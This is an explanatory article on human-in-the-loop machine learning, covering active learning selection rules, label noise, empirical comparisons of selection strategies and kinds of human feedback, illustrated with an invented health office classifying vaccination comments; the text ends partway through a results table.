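# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: feedback that improves a model and feedback that supports interpretation

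## What a human-in-the-loop system is and the two purposes it can serve

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, a model is built or used in repeated rounds, and a person's input in one round changes the next. The model sorts, ranks or produces some material, a person responds to part of it, and the response shapes the following round. For example, a viewer dislikes a film and the recommendations change, or a pathologist redraws a program's outline of a tumor and the program trains on the redrawn version. Most people who build such systems want a more accurate or more useful model. Researchers who study what people mean in interviews, letters or public comments can use much the same loop to understand the material, and they may discard the model afterwards.

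The phrase "human in the loop" is also used more loosely in regulation and advertising, where it often means that somebody checks an automated decision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that this use is misleading because the outcome of the decision does not normally return to the source of the information. They accept the phrase for systems that improve through human feedback, but add that such learning loops do not provide oversight.

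In an invented example of the two purposes, a city's health office has collected 5,000 public comments about vaccination. It wants a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, to flag comments that express mistrust so that staff can answer them quickly. A researcher at a nearby university has the same comments and wants to know what mistrust means to the people who wrote them: whom they distrust, since when, and what might change their minds. Either can succeed without achieving the other's goal.

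### How a model learns from labels and how people score it

A label is the category that a person or a model assigns to an item, here "mistrust" or "no mistrust". Suppose staff at the health office read and label 1,000 of the comments. They train the model on 500 of these and set the other 500 aside.

A simple classifier represents a comment as a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs. It stores a weight for each word, multiplies each count by its weight, adds up the results, and outputs "mistrust" if the total passes a threshold. At the start, the weights are arbitrary and so is the output. Training goes through the labeled comments one at a time, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the weights to bring the two closer. If "rushed" appears mostly in comments that staff labeled as mistrust, its weight increases. Large neural networks have millions or billions of weights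 and use much richer numbers than word counts, but training also adjusts their weights to bring the output closer to the label, without checking whether the label is correct.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "ground truth" for the labels they treat as correct when training or scoring a model. In the health office, these labels are the staff's judgments about the comments they read.

The office set aside 500 comments because a classifier can do well on its training comments simply by fitting their quirks. Only these held-out comments show how the classifier handles comments that played no part in its training. If staff labeled 50 of the 500 as mistrust, and the classifier flags 60 comments, 40 of them among those 50, then it has raised 20 false alarms and missed 10 comments. It is wrong on 30 of the 500, so its accuracy, the share of items it gets right, is 94%. That is only four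 percentage points better than a program that never flags anything, which would score 90%.

The F1 score avoids this trap by leaving out the large mass of comments that nobody wanted flagged and that the classifier rightly passed over. It combines two fractions. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right, 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of right items that the classifier flagged, 40 out of 50, or 0.80. Then

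F1 = 2 × (0.67 × 0.80) / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73.

Scores range from 0 to 1. A program that flags nothing scores 0, and one that flags all 500 comments scores only 0.18 because its precision is 0.10, despite perfect recall.

### Once around the loop

The loop is a way for the office to decide how to spend its time reading the 4,000 comments that nobody has read yet.

A round begins when a person or a rule in the software selects the next comments. Staff could draw them at random, or the software could pick those whose totals lie closest to the threshold, where a small change in the weights would flip the answer. The system then shows each comment to a person, with or without the classifier's suggested label. The person usually responds with a label or a correction, but might also object that the comment belongs in a category nobody has thought of. Where the model writes text, the response is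 often a choice between two outputs, known as preference feedback. The software retrains the model with the new responses included. The process is a loop because the updated weights change which comments are selected next. The office eventually stops, perhaps because the held-out F1 score has not risen for several rounds or because the money has run out.

The researcher can go through the same steps. They select comments by asking the software for ones that resemble a puzzling comment, then read what it shows them and respond by writing a note. But the update is mostly to the researcher's own idea of what mistrust covers, which changes what is worth searching for next. The researcher stops when further comments no longer change the account.

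People can also do more than label data. Wang, Guo and Chen (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, find people involved in data preparation, training and assessment, where they clean records, propose features, compare candidate models and judge the explanations a system gives for its output.

### The usual purpose: an accurate model at low cost

*A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual purpose of a human-in-the-loop system as to "train an accurate prediction model with minimum cost". Large models need many labeled examples, and labeling them all by hand is slow. The survey's remedy is to find a few samples that the model cannot recognize, have people label them, and train the model on them.

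Its table of work on data processing shows how the field reports success. Half of the 28 entries give a figure. Nearly all of these figures are scores for the model, one is a gain in labeling speed, and none measures what the people in the loop came to understand. A system that extracts names and other entities from text rose from an F1 of 0.8376 to 0.8644, and one for discovering knowledge in data went from 67.7% to 88.2% accuracy. A system for extracting relations between entities improved by more than half, from 0.02 to 0.0321, but remained close to useless. Averaging these results would be meaningless because the tasks and starting points differ.

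The idea that a person should watch a model change and steer it as it does entered research on human-computer interaction with Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003). Their tool, Crayons, let designers with no training in machine learning build image classifiers by painting on pictures. The paper's worked example, which Knox reprints in course slides also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, is a skin detector. The user paints a few strokes on a hand and a few on the background. The first classifier labels too much of the picture as background, so the user paints more skin where it failed. The next one catches most of the hand but also some of the background, and the user corrects that too. A few rounds are enough. Training must be fast for this to work, because the user needs to see the result while still looking at the picture. Classical machine learning could tolerate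 training that took a few days.

*Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes how machine-learning specialists once grouped protein structures for a team of biochemists. The specialists would compute a grouping, meet with the biochemists, hear that two proteins should not be together or that a cluster was too small, then adjust the settings and bring a new grouping to the next meeting. Frustrated by this process, they wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in one sitting. In interactive machine learning, according to Amershi and colleagues, updates are instead rapid, affect one aspect of the model at a time, and change it only a little.

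Human-in-the-loop systems go by several names, and *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system has control and chooses which comments the health office's staff should label. In interactive machine learning, the user and the system share control. With Crayons, for example, the user sees the output and decides where to correct it. In machine teaching, a domain expert has control. An experienced vaccination nurse, for example, would decide which examples of mistrust the model should train on, and might first split the idea into simpler parts, without needing to know how the training works. The active learning literature calls the person an "oracle", meaning a source of true labels. However, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but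 Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) notes that a working system has to allow for an oracle who makes mistakes.

People can control how a model learns without controlling the work it is used for. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) compare a video recommender, which takes corrections from people but itself decides what to show, with a physician who prescribes steroids for a diabetic patient's knee and gets a warning from an AI system. The physician weighs the warning and decides, and the treatment would go ahead without the software. They think that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are really of this second kind, which they call AI-in-the-loop, and that a measure such as accuracy is not enough to evaluate them, because the evaluation should be of how the person's work turns out. The researcher with the 5,000 comments is in the same position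 as the physician.

### When a person's understanding is the product

People learn things in these loops even when nobody has planned for it. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who trained the Wekinator, a system that turns gestures into sounds, to recognize bow strokes. In the process, the cellist discovered that their own bowing was less precise than they had believed. This was a welcome side effect of a tool for building instruments, whereas in interpretive research such learning would be the main purpose.

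In *The human is the loop*, Endert, Hossain and colleagues (2014) proposed fitting algorithms into the work analysts already do, gathering evidence and forming hypotheses. They worked on visual analytics, which combines interactive displays with algorithms for exploring large collections of data. They argued that "human in the loop" describes an algorithm that occasionally asks an expert for a correction, and that this leaves analysts facing results out of context. In their program ForceSPIRE, an analyst reading a set of documents can drag two of them together on the screen. The program then finds the features they share, gives those features more weight and rearranges the other documents.

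Qualitative research has terms for what the researcher already does with the vaccination comments. A code is a label that marks a passage as relevant to an idea, and a codebook lists the codes with their definitions. *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, a study of patients, gave every code a short name, a description, notes on where to use it and where not to, and an example from the data. An entry for the vaccination comments might read: "Doubts about motives. The writer questions why an institution recommends the vaccine. Use for remarks about money or targets. Do not use where the writer only doubts the institution's competence. Example: 'They get paid per jab.'"

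*Team-Based Analysis of Large-Scale Qualitative Data* describes how a team develops a list of codes from text-message polls of young people. At least two team members independently read about 100 answers to each question, typically 10 to 20% of the total, and note the ideas they find. The team then compares notes, defines codes, and revises them throughout the analysis.

Thematic analysis is a common method that codes passages in this way and develops the codes into themes. In *PaTAT*, a paper on software for thematic analysis, Gebreegziabher, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that such tools should optimize for what the researcher learns. Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, distinguish a theme, which rests on a shared meaning, from a topic summary, such as "everything people wrote about side effects." The University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions*,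 also by Braun and Clarke, calls for a theme to have a central organizing concept, an idea that captures the core of the pattern, such as "Writers judge this campaign by how the same institution treated them before." Braun and Clarke also say that a codebook is optional. In their own reflexive version, coding stays open, and researchers examine how their position and choices shape the reading.

Thematic analysis can stay close to what a text explicitly says or look for deeper meaning. Interpretive analysis has to look deeper, because it builds a reasoned account of what texts or actions mean to the people involved. *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (Pi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of meaning-making that help to show how deep it has to go. Another invented comment can serve as an example: "Three months I waited for a scan, and now you ring me twice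 a week about a jab."

- At the descriptive level, the writer waited three months for a scan and gets two calls a week about vaccination.
- At the categorical level, the comment goes under "access to care", or perhaps "complaints about phone calls".
- At the interpretive level, the writer takes the calls as a sign that the health service looks after its own targets before its patients, and is wary of the vaccine for that reason.
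- At the theoretical level, an outside concept does some of the work. Reciprocity might be one: the institution asks for cooperation from someone to whom it gave little when care was due.

The comment never mentions trust, and two careful staff members at the health office could easily label it differently. The researcher also has to decide whether the interpretive reading is a good one. Pi and colleagues would judge a description by its fidelity to the source. They would judge an interpretation by whether the text warrants the inference and whether it holds up against other readings, neither of which an F1 score measures.

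### Interpretability is a question about the model

Interpretive analysis is easy to confuse with interpretability, which is how well people can understand a model. The health office is asking about interpretability when it asks why the classifier flagged a certain comment, and the answer may be that "rushed" and "paid" carry high weights. The researcher asks what the writer meant by "rushed". It could refer to the clinical trials, a ten-minute appointment, or being hurried into consent, and the weight on the word is the same in each case. So the researcher may learn very little about the writers from a classifier that anyone can inspect, and may find the one comment that changes the whole account by using an opaque one.

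A human-in-the-loop system can go far into interpretability without doing interpretive analysis in this sense. In *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images* (Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues, 2024), a pathologist corrected a model's color-coded maps of 19 tissue images, which improved the mapping. The pathologist then marked the areas that a second set of models should focus on when sorting the images by cancer subtype, but this did not help. The pathologist also assessed the explanations that accompanied the models' output, and the team used those assessments to look for the causes of failure and to favor models with better explanations. The "interpretation" in the title refers to interpreting what the classifiers were doing.

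## Choosing which items a person should label to improve the model

The health office still has 4,000 unread comments, and its staff have time to label perhaps 300 of them. Active learning uses the model's own output to choose which 300. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), a program that picks its own training data should need fewer labels to reach the same accuracy. Staff first label a small starting set, often a random one, and the software trains a classifier on it. The classifier estimates the probability that each unread comment expresses mistrust. The software uses these estimates to rank the comments by how much their labels would help the model, and shows staff the top ones. Once staff have labeled these, the software retrains the classifier and ranks the remaining comments again.

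In an older variant, the program generated the items for people to label. According to Settles, Lang and Baum tried this in 1992 with a network for handwritten characters, and many of the images it generated were hybrids that matched no character. Ranking a pool of real items avoids that problem.

### Measuring how unsure the model is

A classifier that compares a total with a threshold can also turn the total into a probability. A total exactly at the threshold becomes 0.5, and totals far from it approach 0 or 1. The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the items whose labels the model is least sure of. IEEE's *Active learning* describes it as the default strategy and the baseline for new ones. There are three common ways to put a number on "least sure":

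Least confidence = 1 − P(most probable label)

Margin = P(most probable label) − P(second most probable label)

Entropy = −Σ P(label) × log₂ P(label), summed over all the labels

Suppose the classifier gives three comments mistrust probabilities of 0.97, 0.55 and 0.20. The third comment's most probable label is "no mistrust", at 0.80.

| Probability of mistrust | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
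|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 1 − 0.97 = 0.03 | 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 0.55 | 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 | 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.20 | 1 − 0.80 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.72 |

The software selects comments with a high least-confidence score, high entropy or a small margin. All three rules give staff the 0.55 comment first, then the 0.20 one, then the 0.97 one. With only two labels, the rules always produce the same order, because each depends only on how far the probability is from 0.5. The least-confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that its label is wrong, which is 0.45 for the 0.55 comment. Early in the loop, that estimate may be poor.

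With three or more labels, the rules can pick different items. If the office sorts comments into mistrust, practical questions and support, one comment might get probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The margin rule picks the first, because the gap between its top two probabilities is smaller (0.01 against 0.10). Least confidence picks the second (0.60 against 0.50), and so does entropy (1.57 bits against 1.07). Settles thinks least confidence and especially margin suit projects meant to reduce wrong labels, because they favor items that help distinguish particular categories, but adds that experiments comparing the three rules have given mixed results.

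### Disagreement and diversity

Another way to find useful items, called query by committee, is to train several models from the same set of labeled comments and see where they disagree. To make the models differ, the software might train each on a different random part of the labeled comments or use different kinds of classifier. Each model then votes on every unread comment, and the software applies the entropy formula to the vote shares. With four models, a 2 to 2 split gives a vote entropy of 1 bit, a 3 to 1 split gives 0.81 bits, and a unanimous vote gives 0. Settles reports that committees of two or three models have worked well.

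Both approaches can waste labels on unusual comments. The classifier might give a probability of 0.5 to a comment in a language that nobody else used, but labeling it would teach the classifier almost nothing about the other 3,999. One remedy, described by Settles, is to multiply each comment's uncertainty score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool, so that typical uncertain comments rank higher and isolated ones rank lower.

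Retraining after every label is slow, so most projects ask for 20 or 100 labels at a time, and the comments in a batch can be redundant. If 30 people pasted the same template letter into the office's form and it scores 0.52, the 30 most uncertain comments may all be that letter. Diversity methods guard against this. Some group the uncertain comments by similarity and take one from each group. Core-set selection ignores uncertainty and picks the comments least like those staff have already labeled. Settles cites a study by Guo and Schuurmans in which ordinary selection rules, applied to batches without regard for overlap, often did much worse than random selection.

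### Why theory promises large savings

Suppose 1,000 comments are sorted by how suspicious their wording is, and the ones that express mistrust are exactly those above some threshold. The task is to find that threshold.

In a binary search of the 1,000 sorted comments, the person labels comment 500 first. If the label is "mistrust", the threshold must lie at or below that point, and the software can fill in the label of every comment above it. If the label is "no mistrust", the software can fill in everything below. The person then labels the middle comment of those that remain, and the process repeats. The threshold could be in any of 1,001 places, and ten labels can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so about 10 labels determine all 1,000. Someone who labeled comments in random order would need about 667 labels on average to reach both neighbors of the threshold.

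The advantage grows with the size of the problem. Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that binary search needs only about 20 labels where random labeling needs a million. In general, reducing the error rate to ε takes about 1/ε random labels but only about log₂(1/ε) well-chosen ones.

Real comments don't lie on a line, but a similar method works for them. The software keeps track of every classifier that fits the labels so far. When a new item comes up, it asks a person only if those classifiers disagree, and otherwise fills in the label they share. Dasgupta shows that this also reduces the number of labels needed exponentially in a wide range of cases. Choosing items selectively also helped in small demonstrations. Settles simulated 400 points from two overlapping groups and trained a classifier on 30 labels. Its accuracy was 70% with random selection and 90% with uncertainty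 sampling. On a real task, sorting online posts into baseball and hockey, 30 labels gave 73% and 81%, respectively.

### What wrong and ambiguous answers do to the argument

The binary search depends on every answer being correct. Suppose that comments 701 to 1,000 express mistrust, but a staff member clicks "mistrust" for comment 500. The software now looks for the threshold only in the lower half. The other nine answers are all correctly "no mistrust", so the search ends just below comment 500 and the classifier mislabels the 201 comments from 500 to 700. Nothing in the answers reveals the mistake. If each answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Random labeling tolerates mistakes better, because several hundred labels spread along the line will outweigh one wrong label.

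If people's mistakes are independent, the office can ask three people each question and take the majority answer. The chance of a wrong answer falls from 10% to 2.8%, the chance that all ten are right rises to 75%, and 30 answers are still far fewer than 667. But this works only if there is a right answer to recover. Some comments would strike half of careful readers as mistrustful and the other half as merely blunt, so asking more readers would not settle the label. These comments are likely to lie near the threshold, where most of the questions fall under both binary search and uncertainty sampling.

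Dasgupta gives a lower bound on the number of labels needed. Here ν is the share of items that even the best classifier of the chosen kind gets wrong, and ε is how close the office wants to get to that classifier's error rate. If ν is 0, the number of labels can grow as slowly as log(1/ε). If ν is above 0, some problems need at least about ν²/ε² labels however the items are selected, compared with ν/ε² for random selection, ignoring constants. When ε is small compared with ν, the saving on these problems is therefore no longer exponential, but a factor of at most about 1/ν. That would be tenfold if the best classifier is wrong on 10% of the items, and about threefold if it is wrong on 30%. A tenfold saving would still be very welcome, but measured gains are mostly far smaller.

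### Two reasons for a probability near 0.5

A model's prediction can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few similar items or because the item itself is ambiguous. Researchers often call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatoric uncertainty. More labels reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty.

Two comments can both get an average probability of 0.55 from a committee of two models. One is full of words that hardly occur in the labeled comments, and the models give it 0.90 and 0.20. The other is the one from the person who waited three months for a scan and now gets two calls a week about a jab, and both models give it 0.55. Least confidence, margin and entropy are identical for the two comments when computed from the average, but the committee's disagreement differs. A standard measure of disagreement is the average distance (the Kullback-Leibler divergence)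 between each model's probabilities and the committee's average, which is about 0.40 bits for the first comment and 0 for the second. Labeling the first comment would show which model is closer to correct. The second would do little to improve the classifier if labeled, though it may be the comment that the university researcher most wants to read.

Settles makes a similar split for models that predict a number. Their expected error comes partly from noise in the answers, partly from choosing the wrong kind of model, and partly from variance, which results from training on one limited set of labels. Choosing well which items to label can reduce only the variance. Settles also notes that noise can arise because the model's representation of an item is inadequate. For example, "Oh good, another jab" may be ambiguous to a classifier that counts words but clear to a human reader. More labels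 of the same kind would not help there, but a better representation would.

Agreement within a committee is weaker evidence of a correct prediction than it seems, because models of the same type trained on the same labels can all be confidently wrong about the same items.

### How much selection adds in practice

Settles says that most published results favor active learning, but admits that this may be partly because failures are less likely to be published. Larger and more systematic comparisons have been less favorable.

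Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, ran about 4.6 million combinations of settings, using some 3.6 million hours of processor time. They crossed 92 datasets with 28 implementations of selection strategies, three kinds of classifier, six batch sizes and 100 combinations of starting set and test split for each dataset. Only the margin-based strategies beat random selection overall, and on most datasets the strategies differed by less than 1 percent. Runs that crashed or were too slow left missing results, which they scored as zero, so the ranking partly reflects how fast and reliable the software was. That probably hurt the elaborate strategies most, but it doesn't explain why simple ones such as entropy also failed to beat random selection.

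A small gain from active learning may still be worthwhile, unless another method gives a large one with less effort. Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025), in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, compared active learning with two other ways to train with few labels. Data augmentation trains the model on altered copies of the labeled items, for example two images blended into one. Semi-supervised learning also uses other data, in this case to pretrain the network before training it on the project's labels. They used three image datasets, added 500 labels per round up to a total of 10,000 to 30,000, repeated every experiment 20 times, and averaged accuracy over all rounds. Active learning alone improved on random selection by 1 to 4%. Augmentation and pretraining, with randomly selected labels, improved on random selection alone by up to 60%.

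Part of that 60% may depend on other people's labeling, because one of the pretraining options starts from weights learned on ImageNet, a large set of labeled pictures. But those weights are free to download, while active learning takes a lot of compute because it trains a new classifier every round, or 20 classifiers to reach 10,000 labels. When Werner and colleagues added active learning to the best combination of the other methods, the uncertainty-based strategies still did slightly better than random selection, and none of the strategies that worked was clearly better than the others. Core-set selection did not reliably beat random selection. They conclude that selection is useful for gaining the last few percent of performance. For text, the equivalent first step would be to build a classifier on a pretrained language model.

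Both of these studies simulated the person with a file of correct answers. *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (Totakura, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used labels from real people instead. For each of three datasets, nine or ten workers hired on the freelancing platform Upwork labeled the same 3,000 texts. The workers could decline to label a text. On average, they were right about 74% of the time on news topics, 79% on consumer complaints and 57% on the genres of film plots.

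The team then had eight algorithms buy these labels from a budget over ten rounds, with more accurate workers costing more. Four of the algorithms chose only the texts and assigned workers at random, while the other four also chose the workers. No algorithm was best on all three datasets, but those that had several workers label the same text tended to do better than those that looked for the single best worker. On film plots, Incremental, which relabels texts, performed best even though it acquired only about four texts per round, three of them with correct labels. ImpOr acquired about 28 per round, 13 of them with correct labels, and performed worst. On the news items, the three leading algorithms beat the methods that picked informative texts and ignored labeling errors. They also did better than picking both texts and workers at random, but that difference was not statistically significant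 (p-values of 0.08 to 0.13), and with only three runs per algorithm the study could easily have missed a small difference.

Relabeling has limits too. For 89 of the 3,000 news items, all ten workers chose a label different from the dataset's. One of these items reported that currency traders were gloomier about the dollar than at any time in the previous 18 months. The dataset labels it "World", but nine workers chose "Business", which is not clearly wrong, and one chose "Sports".

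The most favorable recent result comes from a study in which a language model did the labeling. Zhang and Takada (2025), in *Applying LLMs to Active Learning*, had GPT-4o label the items that four selection strategies picked from film reviews, news articles and online comments, and trained a simple classifier on those labels. They started with 50 random items and added five per round. With 145 to 200 labels in all, the classifiers that learned from selected items did better than those that learned from the same number of random ones:

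| Task | Random selection | Active selection | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 77.6% | 85.4% | 7.9 |
| Topic of a news article | 80.3% | 84.9% | 4.6 |
| Toxic or non-toxic comment | 80.0% | 86.4% | 6.4 |

Using GPT-4o's labels instead of the datasets' own lowered accuracy by only about half a point on average. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, though, because Zhang and Takada reported the best strategy for each task, at a stopping point they picked from the same learning curves. A real project has to choose a strategy without seeing how the others would have done.

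Their study also weakens the economic case for selection when a machine supplies the labels. GPT-4o, asked to classify the test items directly, was 4 to 9 points more accurate than the classifiers it had helped to train. It cost $1.17 to $3.23 for 2,000 texts, compared with $0.06 to $0.20 for the classifiers. At those prices, GPT-4o could label all 4,000 of the health office's comments for a few dollars. Careful selection makes more sense when people supply the labels or when there are millions of texts.

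### Why the results differ

A gain of 8 points and a gain of less than 1 percent can both be right, because the studies measured different stages of labeling. Zhang and Takada stopped at 200 labels or fewer, while Werner and colleagues averaged over thousands. Gonsior and colleagues note that most of the benefit comes in the early rounds, after which the results of different strategies converge. Totakura and colleagues saw the same pattern on news items, where accuracy climbed when training began with 50 or 100 correct labels but hardly rose when it began with 500. The health office already trains on 500 labels, so it may be past the stage of large gains.

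Simulated labelers also make selection look better than it is, because they never tire and every label takes them the same effort. According to Settles, real labeling times can vary a lot from item to item, and strategies that ignore this may do no better than random selection when measured by labeling time. The labeler's skill may also matter. Settles cites Baldridge and Palmer, who had one expert and one novice label word parts in a rare language. The expert was more efficient with uncertainty sampling, and the novice with randomly chosen passages. Two people are too few to settle the question, but it is plausible that a beginner learns little from seeing mostly borderline cases.

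Which items are in the starting set seems to matter less than one might expect. Gonsior and colleagues tried 20 different starting sets for each test split and found little effect. Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues (2026), in *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?*, did without a starting set and used image classifiers with random, untrained weights to pick the first batch. Choosing the items with the lowest confidence mostly worked best, with results comparable to those of methods that train on a starting set first. An untrained network's confidence contains no information from labels, so its first picks may not be very different from a random draw.

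Tuning a classifier's settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights, is a harder problem because it takes labeled data, which the project lacks. An experimenter who has all the labels can tune anyway and get results that a user could not, so Werner and colleagues kept the default settings. Results also depend on the software. Gonsior and colleagues found a correlation of only 44.5% between the results of two implementations of one strategy, QUIRE. They also found that a study with fewer than about 2,000 combinations of settings could easily reach a ranking that contradicts the one from the full grid. Five of the 17 earlier comparisons they list had fewer than 1,000.

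Finally, Settles warns that labels selected by one model may be less useful to a new kind of model. If the office replaces its word-counting classifier with a language model next year, its 300 labeled comments will be ones that were hard for word counting. The office also can't use the 300 to estimate the share of mistrust among all the comments, or to measure the classifier's F1 score on ordinary ones, so the held-out comments have to be a random sample.

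### Where selection still pays

Choosing which comments to label helps most clearly when a category is rare. Suppose that 40 of the 4,000 comments express a fear that vaccination records will reach the immigration authorities. Staff who read 200 comments at random will find two of them on average. If they instead read the 200 comments ranked highest by a rough classifier trained on a few examples, and one in ten of those is right, they will find 20. Here the software picks the comments with the highest scores, at least at first, rather than the ones nearest 0.5. The benchmarks are a poor guide to how well this works, because many use artificially balanced categories. Zhang and Takada, for instance, drew 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments because the original collection was badly unbalanced.

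But uncertainty sampling alone may never find a group of items that the classifier confidently gets wrong. Dasgupta constructs a case with four groups of items on a line. The two at the ends hold 45% of the items each, and the two in between hold 5% each. A small random starting set will probably come only from the large groups, so the first threshold falls in one of the small groups, and so does every later item chosen for labeling. The other small group is on the wrong side of the threshold, but the classifier is confident about it, so uncertainty sampling never selects its items. Even with unlimited labels, the error rate stays at 5%, when 2.5% was possible. In the health office, the missed group could be very polite comments from people who would never use the service for their children. The office can guard against this by using part of its 300 labels on comments drawn at random, including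 some that the classifier scores at 0.03.

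## What the person gives back and how the model learns from it

Suppose the software has picked this comment for labeling: "They rushed this through, and the Riverside clinic gets paid per jab." A staff member could label it "mistrust." They could also point out that the word "paid" signaled the mistrust, or that the clinic's name was irrelevant. Later, if the office uses a language model to draft answers, they could choose the better of two drafts. Each kind of response changes a model in a different way, and some of these methods lose most of what the person understood while reading.

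### Labels and words

The software uses a corrected label like any other label. It adds the comment to the training set and retrains the model, or it makes a few more adjustments to the existing weights. The label doesn't include the person's reason for choosing it, so training associates every word in the comment with the label, including "Riverside". Thirty labels are too few to dilute such accidental associations, though thousands would dilute most of them.

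People can instead name the words that matter, and the software can change the weights of those words directly. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) compared this method with correcting labels. They recruited 180 people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and analyzed data from 178. Each person reviewed the same 20 emails, which a classifier had sorted into hockey and baseball. The classifier had trained on only 16 emails and got 76.5% of the test emails right. A third of the participants confirmed or corrected its labels, a third named the three most useful words in each email and the sport they pointed to, and a third gave no feedback. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had influenced the classifier most.

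The researchers applied the feedback after the sessions. For participants who corrected labels, the researchers added the 20 emails to the 16 and retrained the model, which raised accuracy to 83.6% on average. For participants who named words, the researchers raised each word's weight by 20% for the chosen sport and lowered it by 20% for the other, which raised accuracy to 86.2%. Whether participants had seen explanations changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

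About 77% of the words that people named were not among the classifier's own top three, so people were adding information that the 16 emails had not provided. But sport is a favorable case. Participants identified the right sport 91% of the time, chose the wrong one 1% of the time, and were otherwise unsure, and a word like "goalie" points to hockey wherever it occurs. The word "rushed" is less dependable. If the health office raised its weight by 20%, the classifier would also flag more comments from people who only wanted a longer appointment.

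### Editing the data and the rules

Health workers who don't understand a model's weights may still know that a blood pressure of zero is a mistake. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) let them use that knowledge to edit the training data. In the study, 70 health workers, most of them under 30, had fifteen minutes to improve a model that predicted diabetes from the records of 768 women and started at 80% accuracy. They could drop a variable, set upper and lower limits on its values, or accept automatic repairs, and the software then retrained the model. One group saw a description of the training data, including its quality problems. Another saw the model's main rules and most important variables, and a third saw all of this information.

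In the group that saw everything, 88.8% of participants raised the accuracy. The paper reports 59.25% for the 25 people who saw the data description and 40% for the 27 who saw the model's rules. These percentages give whole numbers of people only if the two group sizes are reversed, so the paper has probably swapped either the percentages or the group sizes. Either way, the group that saw everything did significantly better than both others. It also reported a heavier workload, and the three groups did not differ in trust or in how well they understood the system.

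Every group in the study saw some explanation, so the results cannot show that explanations work better than no explanation. Participants also watched the accuracy on the test data as they worked, tried as many changes as they liked, and kept the best, so some of their gains may come from changes that happened to suit that test set.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also interviewed 30 other health workers. Fourteen valued the manual controls for their flexibility or for what they learned by using them. One nurse said that seeing how a change affected the predictions helped confirm what the nurse already knew. The cellist learned from the Wekinator in a similar way, as a by-product of improving a model.

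Rules let a person change how a model decides directly, rather than through the data. *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (Yang, Kandogan and colleagues, 2019) describes RulesLearner, a program whose model is a set of rules. The software first learns candidate rules from labeled sentences. For example, a rule might match any sentence whose verb is in the past tense and appears in a list of buying verbs. An engineer approves, rejects or edits each rule, and the finished model flags any sentence that matches an approved rule. The engineer can remove a condition to make a rule match more sentences or add one to make it match fewer, and the screen shows how each change affects precision and recall on the training sentences.

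Six engineers worked on finding sentences in business contracts about communication between the parties. Four started from the machine's rules. The other two wrote rules from scratch; one had experience similar to that of the first four, and the other had more than ten years. The training sentences came from IBM's own contracts and the test sentences from other companies' contracts.

| Who or what made the model | F1 on the test contracts |
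|---|---|
| Neural network, no person involved | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| Engineer writing rules from scratch | 0.22 |
| Engineer with over ten years' experience, from scratch | 0.56 |
| Best engineer editing the machine's rules | 0.55 |
| Second-best engineer editing the machine's rules | 0.39 |
| Weakest engineer editing the machine's rules | 0.11 |

One of the four clearly beat the neural network. Yang and colleagues report in their introduction that participants outperformed the network on F1 "by a range of 35.58% to 43.72%", but those numbers are the network's own F1 scores. Because some conditions had only one engineer, the study shows little more than that the method can work.

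The most instructive result is the weakest one, from the engineer whose rules scored 0.78 on the training sentences and 0.11 on the test contracts. The training score was on the screen throughout. Afterwards the engineer said they had never worked on communication clauses. Yang and colleagues suspect that the engineer picked rules by the score on the screen, which only measured how well the rules fit IBM's contracts. The experienced engineers could presumably tell which rules described communication in general and which described IBM's drafting habits.

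Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Editable XAI* (explainable AI), studied edits that fit one set of cases and fail on another. Their program approximates a neural network with a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the living area above this size?" When a person edits the tree, the program converts it back into an equivalent neural network, which becomes the new model. In one version, the person can also ask the program to adjust the thresholds or rearrange the questions, within limits the person sets.

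The 43 participants, mostly students, worked on predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read the tree, 14 edited it by hand, and 14 edited it with the software's help. Chen and colleagues deliberately split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the starting model on the first, and gave participants a guideline tree derived from the second. The guideline stood in for expert knowledge missing from the model.

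| Average result | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' success at predicting the model's answer on house prices, tree hidden | 61.6% | 82.5% | 80.6% |
| The same, tree visible | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Model's accuracy on data that fits the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Model's accuracy on the data it first trained on | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |

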